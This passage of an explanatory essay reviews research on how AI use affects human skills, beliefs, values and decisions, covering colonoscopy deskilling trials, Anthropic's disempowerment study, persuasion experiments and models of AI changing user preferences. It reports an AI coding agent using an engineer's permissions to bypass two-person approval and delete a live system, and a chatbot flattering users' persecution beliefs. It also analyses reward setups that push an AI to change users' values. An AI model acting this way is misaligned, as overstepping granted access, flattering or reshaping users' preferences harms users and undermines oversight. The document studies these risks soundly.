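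A Norwegian trial then found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For the less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9 per cent before the AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, neither group's rate after the AI's removal differed significantly from its rate before.

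Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so a temporary effect could have worn off. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the AI enough to lose any skill, since it had made no measurable difference to their results. The less experienced doctors were learning throughout the study, and their general improvement could have hidden a small loss.

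*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues, attracted even more attention but had less data. Over four months, 54 adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions, using a chatbot, a search engine or no aid, while the researchers recorded their brain activity. The chatbot users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and after the first session 83 per cent of them could not quote accurately from the essay they had just written. Only 18 people returned for a session in which they switched conditions, and nine of them went from the chatbot to writing alone. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recommend a more conservative reading. Less brain activity during an easier task doesn't necessarily indicate harm, and people seldom memorise text they didn't compose.

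| Study | Can it show that AI caused the effect? | When did the researchers test people without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, except in the first trial, because of its unequal exclusions | Immediately after 10 to 15 minutes |
| Bastani and colleagues | Yes | After practice sessions in one school term |
| Shen and Tamkin | Yes for the overall gap, no for the patterns of use | Within minutes |
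| Budzyń and colleagues | No | During the first three months of routine AI use |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Weakly, since every doctor went through the phases in the same order | In the months after the AI's removal |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | Only for immediate effects, and in a small sample | In one later session, with nine people who had used the chatbot |

### Evidence that offloading can be harmless

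Earlier tools raised the same worry. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses (analyses that pool many studies) of calculator use in schools, one from 1986 covering 79 studies and one from 2003 covering 54. Both found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. A pooled analysis of 57 studies with over 400,000 older adults also linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This finding is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because people whose minds are failing may stop using computers.

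Margondai and colleagues hypothesize that AI differs from a calculator because it can take over composing an argument as well as the steps within it. Aviation may be a closer comparison for the skill of checking AI. When automation goes wrong, pilots need to keep track of the situation, diagnose the failure and decide what to do next. Margondai and colleagues report that automation weakens these abilities but leaves manual flying skills largely intact.

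AI can also teach. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of the randomised evidence, describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people and supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. People who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 participants, mathematics help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent with no help.

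The harm therefore seems to depend on whether the user still does the thinking, and many people don't when left to themselves. FutureEd describes records of online mathematics work in which high school students' average time on a word problem fell by 31 per cent between early 2023 and late 2025, while time on graphing problems stayed about the same. The researchers believe that some students were spending only seconds on the word problems because AI was answering them. A tutor that withholds answers doesn't protect people who get them from an ordinary chatbot instead.

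### A model of irreversible decline

The Norwegian trial followed its less experienced doctors for about two years, but none of these studies covers the decades over which general mental abilities change, so claims about the long run rest on models. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, start from research on ageing. That research distinguishes fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. Each supports the other, since people acquire knowledge by reasoning and use knowledge when they reason. With X for fluid and Y for crystallised intelligence, both on a scale like that of IQ, the model without AI is approximately:

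dX/dt = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

dY/dt = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161X

The left-hand side of each equation is a rate of change per year. On the right, the constant is a steady gain, the negative term is a loss that grows with the level, and the last term is the support from the other kind of intelligence. X and Y settle at about 88 and 105. At those levels, knowledge gains about 14 points a year from reasoning and 2 from other sources, and loses 16.

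In the model, the third variable, AI capability, reaches its ceiling almost at once, while human abilities take decades to adjust. As AI becomes more capable relative to people, it changes the coefficients in the two equations. In the harmful scenario, it shrinks the 0.161 coefficient because people who hand over their reasoning learn less from each problem.

The steady level of knowledge then falls, and at some point it ceases to exist. The current level of knowledge is like a ball resting in a hollow beside a ridge, where the hollow is the stable state and the ridge is an unstable one, called a saddle. As AI becomes more capable, the hollow gets shallower and the ridge gets closer, until the two merge and the ball rolls away. This is called a saddle-node bifurcation. In the main example, it happens when the part of AI capability that doesn't depend on human ability reaches 11.98, on a scale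 where 100 is the performance of a well-educated adult. Knowledge recovers more slowly from any disturbance as that point approaches. Once knowledge has fallen past the unstable state, making AI slightly less capable would restore the stable state, but knowledge wouldn't return to it.

With these equations, the stable level of knowledge has dropped from 105 to about 33 by the time it vanishes, and AI has removed roughly 64 per cent of what reasoning contributes to learning. Nobody could overlook scores that low. However, people's knowledge would take decades to fall that far, and AI could pass the threshold within a few years, so scores could still look fairly normal when the stable state disappeared.

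All of this is a hypothesis. Jolakoski and colleagues chose a range of values for the strength of AI's influence instead of estimating it, and they know of no multi-year record of human abilities under sustained AI use from which to estimate it. If AI strengthens the link between reasoning and learning, both kinds of intelligence rise under the same equations. The experiments are also far removed from the model's variables, because missing some practice with fractions or a code library is very different from a decline in general reasoning.

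### Who trains the next checkers

Skills can also disappear from a profession without anyone in it getting worse, if the experts retire and nobody has trained their successors. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls this the "Missing Junior Loop". The insurer's auditor can spot a bad decision because she spent years settling small claims herself. Once software settles the small claims, the office has no reason to hire the clerks who would have become auditors.

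Catalini and colleagues describe how a society's stock of experience, S, changes over time:

dS/dt = δ · E^γ · (M + σP)^(1−γ) − d · S

E is time spent in education, M is time spent on routine work and P is time spent on simulated practice. Both σ and γ lie between 0 and 1; σ measures how realistic the simulation is, and γ measures how much theory matters compared with practice. δ sets how quickly people learn, and d is the rate at which experience is lost. Because the model multiplies education by practice, neither can fully replace the other. If juniors do no routine work and no simulations, nobody gains new experience, however long they study.

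If theory and practice matter equally (γ = 0.5) and automation removes three quarters of the practice, new experience arrives at half the former rate and the stock of experience eventually halves. If practice stopped altogether and experience faded at 5 per cent a year, half the stock would be gone in about 14 years. These values are only illustrative, but they show how slowly the damage would appear, since for the first few years the office would still have its old auditors, and its costs would be lower.

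The model links experience to the cost of checking:

cost to verify = w · t / S

Here w is the expert's pay and t is the time it takes to find out whether a decision was right, which is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for an investment. With pay unchanged, halving S doubles the cost. Meanwhile, computing power and accumulated data make automation cheaper. Catalini and colleagues define a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. They expect the gap to widen. They also expect companies to use AI for tasks in the gap anyway, because the company keeps the savings while others bear much of the risk.

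Experienced staff may speed this up. When the auditor corrects the software, she produces training data for the next version, which needs her less. Using a second AI to check the first could reduce the need for experts, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots, in which case their agreement would create false confidence.

They cite a fall in demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI as consistent with their account. But hiring can fall for other reasons, and the fall doesn't show that the remaining experts are worse at checking. They also assume in their equation that people learn from doing the work and from simulations, but not from supervising AI. The programmers who questioned the assistant's code until they understood it provide a little evidence that people can also learn from supervising, if they have time to do it properly.

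Catalini and colleagues' main remedy is simulated practice. AI could generate thousands of realistic insurance claims, including rare and deceptive ones, and a trainee could learn from them faster than from the claims that happen to come in. But junior clerks used to learn while doing work the insurer needed. With simulations, somebody has to pay for training that produces nothing to sell, and an insurer that skips it can try to hire auditors trained elsewhere.

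## How AI use changes beliefs, values and decisions

The insurer's auditor could keep all her skills and still come to judge claims differently because of the software she uses. Using AI can change what people believe, what they value and who makes their decisions, and any of these can change without the others.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister. He acquires a false belief if it wrongly convinces him that she meant to humiliate him. Even if he understands her correctly, his values could change, so that he now thinks standing up for himself matters more than getting on with his family, which he would have denied a month earlier. And even if his beliefs and values stay the same, he hands over decisions if he asks the chatbot what to write to her, sends its answer unaltered, and does the same with his next twenty family messages.

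He can check the belief by asking his sister. He has no similar test for the value, because he would now judge it by his new standards. He could easily notice that he had handed over decisions, but also easily excuse it if each message was better than the one he would have written.

### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large-scale attempt to measure all three. Two of the four researchers are from Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Values here are guiding principles that hold across situations, not passing preferences. On this definition, losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see reality accurately,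 or to judge or act according to their own values.

One example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

A transcript seldom shows a person's real values, so the researchers looked for conversations that could lead to these outcomes. They analyzed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three dimensions. For value judgments, "mild" meant that the user occasionally asked for the AI's opinion, "moderate" that the user regularly treated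 it as the judge of right and wrong, and "severe" that the user systematically handed over moral judgment to it. The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had occurred, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it had occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
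| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. At 100 million conversations a day, the severe rate for beliefs would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily.

Claude distorted beliefs more often by agreeing emphatically with what users already suspected, for example that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them, than by inventing facts, which it seldom did. Some users asked for moral verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely disputed the answer. Others asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them, and sometimes regretted it immediately, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Anthropic concludes in its summary that people mostly gave up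 their judgment voluntarily and that Claude went along. Reducing flattery would therefore help with false beliefs but wouldn't stop people asking to be told what to do.

### Why potential is not measured harm

Sharma and colleagues compare the AI to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The doctor could do great harm, but whether they do depends on how they use that position. Similarly, a user who hands a moral question to Claude might get the same answer they would have reached alone.

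The study could also have missed harm, because it examined each conversation separately and counted regret only when the user expressed it in the same conversation. It is therefore hard to tell why it found no confirmed cases of value distortion. Such cases might be rare, or people whose values have shifted might not regret the change.

The ratings are also approximate. More than 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated every severe case as moderate would still be within one level on all of them.

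The figures also do not show how many people are affected. If severe belief distortion occurred at random across conversations, someone who had 1,000 conversations would have a 54 per cent chance of experiencing it at least once. If a few vulnerable users account for most cases, nearly everyone else could have thousands of conversations without experiencing it. A reader of the LessWrong post *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* suggested that good advice might also weaken the habit of deciding for oneself, and that the study's categories would have trouble capturing this.

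The researchers looked for a trend by rating over 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics explains only part of the increase, because the rates also rose within those topics.

The rise might still come from a change in who sends feedback. Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations are worrying and 40 are complaints about simple failures. If a better model eliminates those complaints, the worrying share rises from 5 to over 8 per cent, even though worrying conversations are no more common. Sharma and colleagues also mention new model releases and users growing more comfortable confiding in AI as possible causes, and they don't claim to know which explanation is right.

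Users gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to the average conversation. They did so less often than average when there were signs that they had judged or acted against their own values, partly because regret counted as one of those signs. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave a thumbs up more often than average.

Companies use human ratings in training, so an assistant could learn to give more disempowering replies if people rate them highly. One study tested this with a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like, on 360 prompts designed to invite such replies. For each prompt, the researchers used the model to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 candidate answers. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the candidates overall, so the preference model neither strongly encouraged this behaviour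 nor guarded against it.

### Two experiments on values

Researchers can test whether AI changes people's values by measuring those values before and after a conversation with it. The results of two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on how long the change lasts.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were on a nine-point scale. In one act, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. After rating four of the acts, participants discussed each for five minutes with a chatbot secretly instructed to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. After rating the other four, they chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated every act again straight away, and 47 did so once more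 about two weeks later.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating among those 47 people fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 at the follow-up. When it argued for strictness, the average among the 26 people whose ratings had started low enough rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 at the follow-up. The average hardly moved after the unrelated chats. Participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the persuasion, but the test is indirect.

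The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people answer a second time. Averaging over all the control acts hides this drift because high ratings fall while low ones rise. Teng and colleagues therefore separated the control acts by their starting rating. Neither group changed significantly within the session, so the immediate effect looks real. But over the next two weeks, the high control ratings fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed where they were. Teng and colleagues take this stability as evidence of lasting persuasion, but the gap between the two narrowed because the control ratings fell. Comparing the total change over two weeks between control acts and acts targeted by the chatbot that started at the same rating would settle the question.

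*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with chatbots that were instructed to help people reason without recommending anything or promoting any values. In it, 200 American adults were randomly assigned to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a fixed AI-written text. They read three real dilemmas, one at a time, and wrote advice on each. In one, a person had been offered a better job in another city, but their partner preferred to stay. Participants got AI help only with the second dilemma.

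After each dilemma, participants filled in a different part of a standard values questionnaire, rating on a six-point scale how much they resembled the people it described. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating, to show which values mattered more to that person than others, and calculated:

personal focus = (4·OC + 3·SE)/7 − (5·CO + 5·ST)/10

OC (openness to change) includes independence, SE (self-enhancement) includes achievement and power, CO (conservation) includes security and tradition, and ST (self-transcendence) includes concern for others. Each is weighted by the number of questions on it.

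Compared with the control group, personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. Most of the rise came from self-enhancement, as people gave relatively more weight to their own success while rating their concern for others about as highly as before. By the next dilemma, which they faced without AI, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08, too small to distinguish from chance. About a third of that shrinkage came from the control group, whose personal focus rose slowly throughout.

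The chatbot users also spent about four minutes longer on the middle dilemma, so extra thinking time may have caused some of the shift. Their opinion of the chatbot didn't predict how much they shifted, which suggests that users can't reliably report this kind of influence.

| | Teng and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 in Hong Kong, 47 at follow-up | 200 in the United States |
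| AI's instructions | Move the rating in a set direction | Help the user reason and recommend nothing |
| Control | Chats on unrelated topics | A fixed AI-written text on the same dilemma |
| Measure | Immorality of particular acts | Relative importance of general values |
| Follow-up | The same acts after 14 to 16 days | A new dilemma later in the same session |
| Result | Ratings still changed | Shift no longer detectable |

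The obvious explanation for the different results is that only one of the chatbots was trying to persuade. Other research gives this some support. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, without a chatbot, that deliberately targeted people's values and had effects still detectable four weeks later.

But the experiments also measured different things. Teng and colleagues asked about the same manager two weeks later, so participants may have remembered a good excuse for the manager without caring any less about fairness in general. Rahman and colleagues asked new questions about a new situation, which made their follow-up a harder test of persistence even though it came much sooner. To isolate the effect of persuasion, researchers would have to run the same conversation with and without the instruction to persuade, using the same questions and follow-up for both.

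A chatbot designed to persuade can still have little effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, which would take an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. Another group had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly and kept them on the subject. Their attitudes moved by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to take an average person to about the 64th percentile.

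### Permissions that outlast their purpose

An AI agent, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions, can take over decisions without changing anyone's beliefs or values. The insurer in the opening examples chose to raise its limit for small claims every year, but an agent's authority can also grow because nobody withdraws old permissions.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases, in which something went wrong between a person and a deployed AI system, into 12 kinds of failure. In 44 incidents, permission given for one purpose had come to cover other purposes, and in 28 of those 44 the agent was working largely on its own.

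In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug using an engineer's access permissions. Two people normally had to approve changes to live systems, but the engineer's permissions let the agent bypass that rule. It decided to delete and rebuild the system it was working on, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Amazon had trusted the engineer with that access but had never decided to trust the agent with it. In another case, Microsoft's Copilot kept returning material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them.

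These numbers are a poor measure of how often authority expands, because the databases contain only publicly reported problems. They would not include a permission that gradually expanded unnoticed and caused no damage. The search also missed some relevant reports. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that more than 200 of the unchecked records did too.

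Permissions that expire automatically would help, but few researchers have worked on them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, found many ways to grant or check permission but almost none to revoke it or let it lapse. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports a similar gap in research systems. Most of the commercial agents it examined do let users change earlier permissions, but users still have to remember that they granted them.

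When an AI agent asks for permission before every action, people stop reading the requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. That could be sensible if nearly all the requests are harmless, as long as users refuse the dangerous ones. The company says its automatic checks did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested.

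According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. They may be right to trust it more. But when a company makes automatic approval the default, as Anthropic has for several of its plans, many users will delegate these decisions without choosing to.

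### Compared with friends, schools and media

People have always absorbed beliefs and values from one another, so AI influence is a new problem only if it is stronger, longer-lasting or harder to correct than the influence it replaces.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that a single conversation with AI moved attitudes by 12.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.3 for human persuaders. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen by about 85 per cent, to 1.9 points, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The back-and-forth seems to make AI more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with AI were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI.

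*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI changed behaviour about as much as door-to-door canvassing and direct messaging did in other studies, and often more. But the conversations that changed attitudes most were not generally the ones that changed behaviour most.

Canvassers and expert persuaders are poor proxies for friends and schools, which influence people over years through example, affection and habit as much as argument. Friends and teachers also disagree with one another, and a parent can read a school's textbooks. Everyone sees the same newspaper article, so its critics can answer it. Chatbot conversations are private and differ between users, so outsiders have trouble noticing bias in them. A few companies' models also serve very large numbers of people, so a small bias shared by those models could push all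 their users in the same direction. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini shifted people's priorities in nearly the same direction, although the advice people wrote didn't become more alike.

AI may also replace other influences. In *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, teenagers describe confiding in AI instead of friends, parents or partners. The man who asks a chatbot about his sister may no longer ask a friend who knows them both and might tell him he is being unfair. Posts like these can't show how common this is. If it is common, comparing AI's influence with that of one friend at a time would underestimate AI's effect.

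No study has yet shown what years of regular AI use do to people's values. The longest studies measure other things, such as well-being and mood. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, about a year apart. It linked sustained companionship with lower well-being, but only 439 of the 1,182 people answered the second survey. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which AI designed to seek a relationship improved people's mood at first, but the benefit faded.

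Short studies can't show how much AI use changes people over several years, because that depends on whether small effects add up. Suppose that a chatbot moved its users by 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks, as in Kalla's experiment. If nothing faded, the total would be about 0.22 after one year and 1.1 after five, enough to move an average person to the 86th percentile. If half of the accumulated effect wore off every eight weeks, the total would never exceed 0.07. The experiments on political persuasion suggest that much of the effect of a single conversation wears off, but daily users keep having new conversations. A company could test whether the effects add up by randomly assigning consenting users to slightly different versions of a model and surveying their values every year.

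## Aligning AI to preferences it can change

Suppose a company builds an AI to give each user what she wants, and the AI's choices also affect what she wants. Her wishes may be different after it acts, so "do what the user wants" no longer specifies a single course of action. The AI could serve her earlier wishes or her later ones, or it could steer her towards wishes that are easier to satisfy.

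Influenceable preferences are those that an AI's actions can change. The experiments on chatbots and values suggest that chatbots can change at least some human preferences for a while. Even if an honest AI understood its user perfectly, and knew what she wants now and what she would want after every possible change, that knowledge wouldn't settle which of those wishes should count.

### Rewards that depend on a state of mind

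*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) states the problem mathematically, starting from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an AI that makes a series of choices. The model consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The AI looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total score.

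The standard model has a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of them, R_θ, one for each state of mind θ that the user could be in. θ covers anything that affects her scores, so it includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Actions can change θ along with the world, and the model therefore needs the probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

that action a moves the world from state s to s′ and the user from state of mind θ to θ′.

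Sometimes a single policy is best by every reward function the user could come to have, and the AI can follow it. When no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous". Somebody then has to decide which reward functions count before anyone can say which policy is best.

In one of their examples, an AI can either leave a man, Bob, alone or show him conspiracy theories. At first Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to the conspiracy theories. But seeing the theories makes him a believer, and he then gives them 100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, three steps of leaving him alone earn 30, while three steps of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The best policy by this measure is to convert him, although he objects strongly beforehand.

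### Ten weeks of serious or light content

In an invented example, the main candidate objectives lead to different choices. An app chooses what a woman reads for ten weeks. Serious content scores 6 a week by her initial values and doesn't change them. Light content scores only 2 a week by those values, but a week of it changes them, and by her new values it scores 9 a week.

| Which values count | Serious content | Light content | The app chooses |
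|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial values | 60 | 10 × 2 = 20 | Serious |
| Her values at each moment | 60 | 2 + 9 × 9 = 83 | Light |
| Her final values | 60 | 10 × 9 = 90 | Light |
| The values she would have had without the app (here, her initial ones) | 60 | 20 | Serious |

Scoring each week by the values she has at the time lets high scores in later weeks make up for a bad first week, even though it seems respectful because she is the one living through each week. Light content loses by 11 points to 12 over two weeks but wins by 20 to 18 over three. Carroll and colleagues compare this scoring to recommender systems that learn from clicks. They prove a general version of the result for cases with two possible sets of values and a change that can't be undone. If the AI can get a higher long-run average score by changing the user, changing her is the best policy once it plans far enough ahead.

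Making the AI plan less far ahead removes that incentive but can create others. For example, clickbait gets a click today but makes users trust later recommendations less, and a system that looks only one step ahead ignores that loss of trust. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid clickbait.

Final values have a different appeal, because people often understand an experience better afterwards. Carroll and colleagues liken this objective to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them. An answer can then score well by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information. In the reading example, light content would win by 9 to 6 even if the app planned for only one week, because the woman's original opinion of it never counts. This objective allows an AI to change people in any way, as long as they approve afterwards.

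Judging the app by the woman's initial values gives the verdict most people would want here, but this standard fails in other cases. If she had started with a taste for light content, the app would keep her on it, and if she grew out of it, the app would try to lead her back. Asking her again every year wouldn't necessarily help, because she would give the same answer if the app had kept her tastes the same. Serving initial values can even make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI motivates him to become one, but he hates the life, and the AI keeps encouraging him because only his earlier ambition counts.

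The last row of the table allows for ordinary growth by using the values she would have developed anyway. This gives up on any improvement the AI could have helped with, and it doesn't prevent the poet's misery. It also requires a comparison with life without the AI. A company could estimate the difference for one app by withholding it from some users for a year. After a decade of gradual integration there might be nobody left to compare with, because the users' friends, teachers and newspapers would all rely on AI too. Nobody could then say what the doctor from the opening examples would have considered a good consultation if she had never used her program.

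Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The most cautious, their own proposal, permits a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the user could come to have. If the woman would have read serious content anyway, light content fails, because her initial values give light content 20 points and serious content 60. Doing nothing always passes, and in Bob's case it is the only policy that does. They conclude that each of the eight objectives either allows influence that people would object to or forbids so much that the AI is of little use.

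### The same numbers with a different story

Now suppose the app chooses how the woman spends her evenings. The 6 points a week come from podcasts she already likes. The alternative is concerts, which bore her in the first week but she then comes to love. The numbers are the same as before, but most people would now want the app to suggest the concerts. An AI that protected her initial values would have stopped her from learning to love music.

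Carroll and colleagues make the same point with an AI personal trainer. Diana is tired and doesn't want the AI to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges. The researchers give Diana's case the same scores as Bob's. Many people would approve of the AI's influence on Diana but object to its influence on Bob, so no rule that looks only at the actions, scores and probabilities can get both cases right. The researchers accept that this is partly because the model leaves things out, such as how each change came about, which a fuller description could include.

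People face this puzzle even without AI. Someone who expects parenthood to change her values has to decide whether to choose by her present values or her later ones, as Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves* points out. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) summarises the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's answer, which is to give the values of past, present and future selves each a weight and combine them. In the light content story, if only the woman's first and last selves count, light content wins when her first self gets less than about 43 per cent of the weight. With equal weights it loses by 55 to 60. The concerts lose by the same margin, so weights don't distinguish the two stories either.

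Holding on to old values can also leave people badly suited to a world that has changed. Tomašev and colleagues model this with a user's values V, her assistant's picture of those values M, and the values E that would suit current conditions:

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its picture of her, w is how fast she learns from experience, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture. If E moves at a steady speed v, her values end up trailing behind it by

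lag = v(α + λ)/(λw)

With the default learning rate (w = 0.05) and no assistant, she trails by 20 times the distance that E moves in one step. The default assistant (α = λ = 0.1) doubles that lag to 40, and an assistant with five times the influence raises it to 120. The assistant has no aims of its own in this model, and it increases her lag only because its information about her is out of date. An assistant with the default influence that updated ten times as fast would cut the lag to 22.

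She would have trouble noticing how much the assistant holds her back. The gap between her values and its estimate of them settles at v/λ no matter how strongly it influences her, so an assistant that holds her back a lot seems to understand her as well as one that holds her back a little. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". When they simulated a sudden large change in conditions, people under weak influence recovered quickly, while people under strong influence stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants.

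This result follows partly from the model's assumptions. Its assistants can pull people only towards the past, whereas a real assistant could also tell its user what had changed. The model also assumes that each set of conditions has one set of values that suits it best. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that those values are morally right, and they note that resisting social change is sometimes a duty.

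### Tests of legitimate change

The way a change came about might distinguish good changes from bad ones, even if the numbers can't. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, says that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. The same issue arises in ordinary training when someone gives two different answers to the same moral question and a developer has to decide whether to follow the later one. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that the developer should update the target if the person has thought it over, but treat the difference as noise if the answer merely fluctuates.

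One test is whether the person endorses the change on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds on Carroll and colleagues' model and includes this test among five limits on what an AI may do to its user's preferences. Kanwal and Tran would measure endorsement by how dissatisfied the user is, at the end of some period, with the way things went. But the woman who has spent ten weeks on light content isn't dissatisfied, so the test, used alone, has the same flaw as judging by her final values.

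Philosophers call a related problem adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to the options they have. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A person who can no longer concentrate on a long article may sincerely prefer short ones, and more reflection may not reveal that anything is missing. But we shouldn't dismiss every adapted preference. A runner who takes up swimming after an injury has adapted to having fewer options, but her love of swimming is still real and good for her.

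Asking for consent in advance avoids relying on the changed person's opinion. The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience explains why this may not be enough. An experience is transformative in her sense if it teaches people something they couldn't have learned without it and also changes their core preferences. In her talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines an offer to become a vampire. The vampires all recommend it but say a human can't understand what it is like. Her standard real-life example is having a child. Sebo and Paul (2019) argue in *Effective altruism and transformative experience* that nobody has good evidence for predicting the value of such an outcome when they decide, so consent to it can't be fully informed.

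Her critics reply that people can know a good deal beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports the argument that looking after a much younger sibling gives some idea of parenthood. That reply seems right for a reading app, which users can try for a week or ask a friend about. It works less well for slow changes. The encyclopedia's example is love, where decades of coffees and dinners transform people though no single one does. Similarly, the woman could agree to every week's reading without ever having agreed to become the person she is ten years later. The app could ask her once a year whether she likes how she is changing, but she would already have changed slightly each time she answered.

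Another test rules out preference changes caused by manipulation, such as deceiving people, pressuring them or exploiting their weaknesses. This would explain why Bob's case seems worse than Diana's, if the conspiracy theories are false and the trainer's nudges are honest. But an AI can change people a great deal without manipulating them. An app could do it by choosing which accurate articles to show. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, chatbots instructed to recommend nothing still shifted people's priorities. A system that learns from clicks may also exploit a weakness that nobody at the company knows about, and it isn't clear whether that counts as manipulation.

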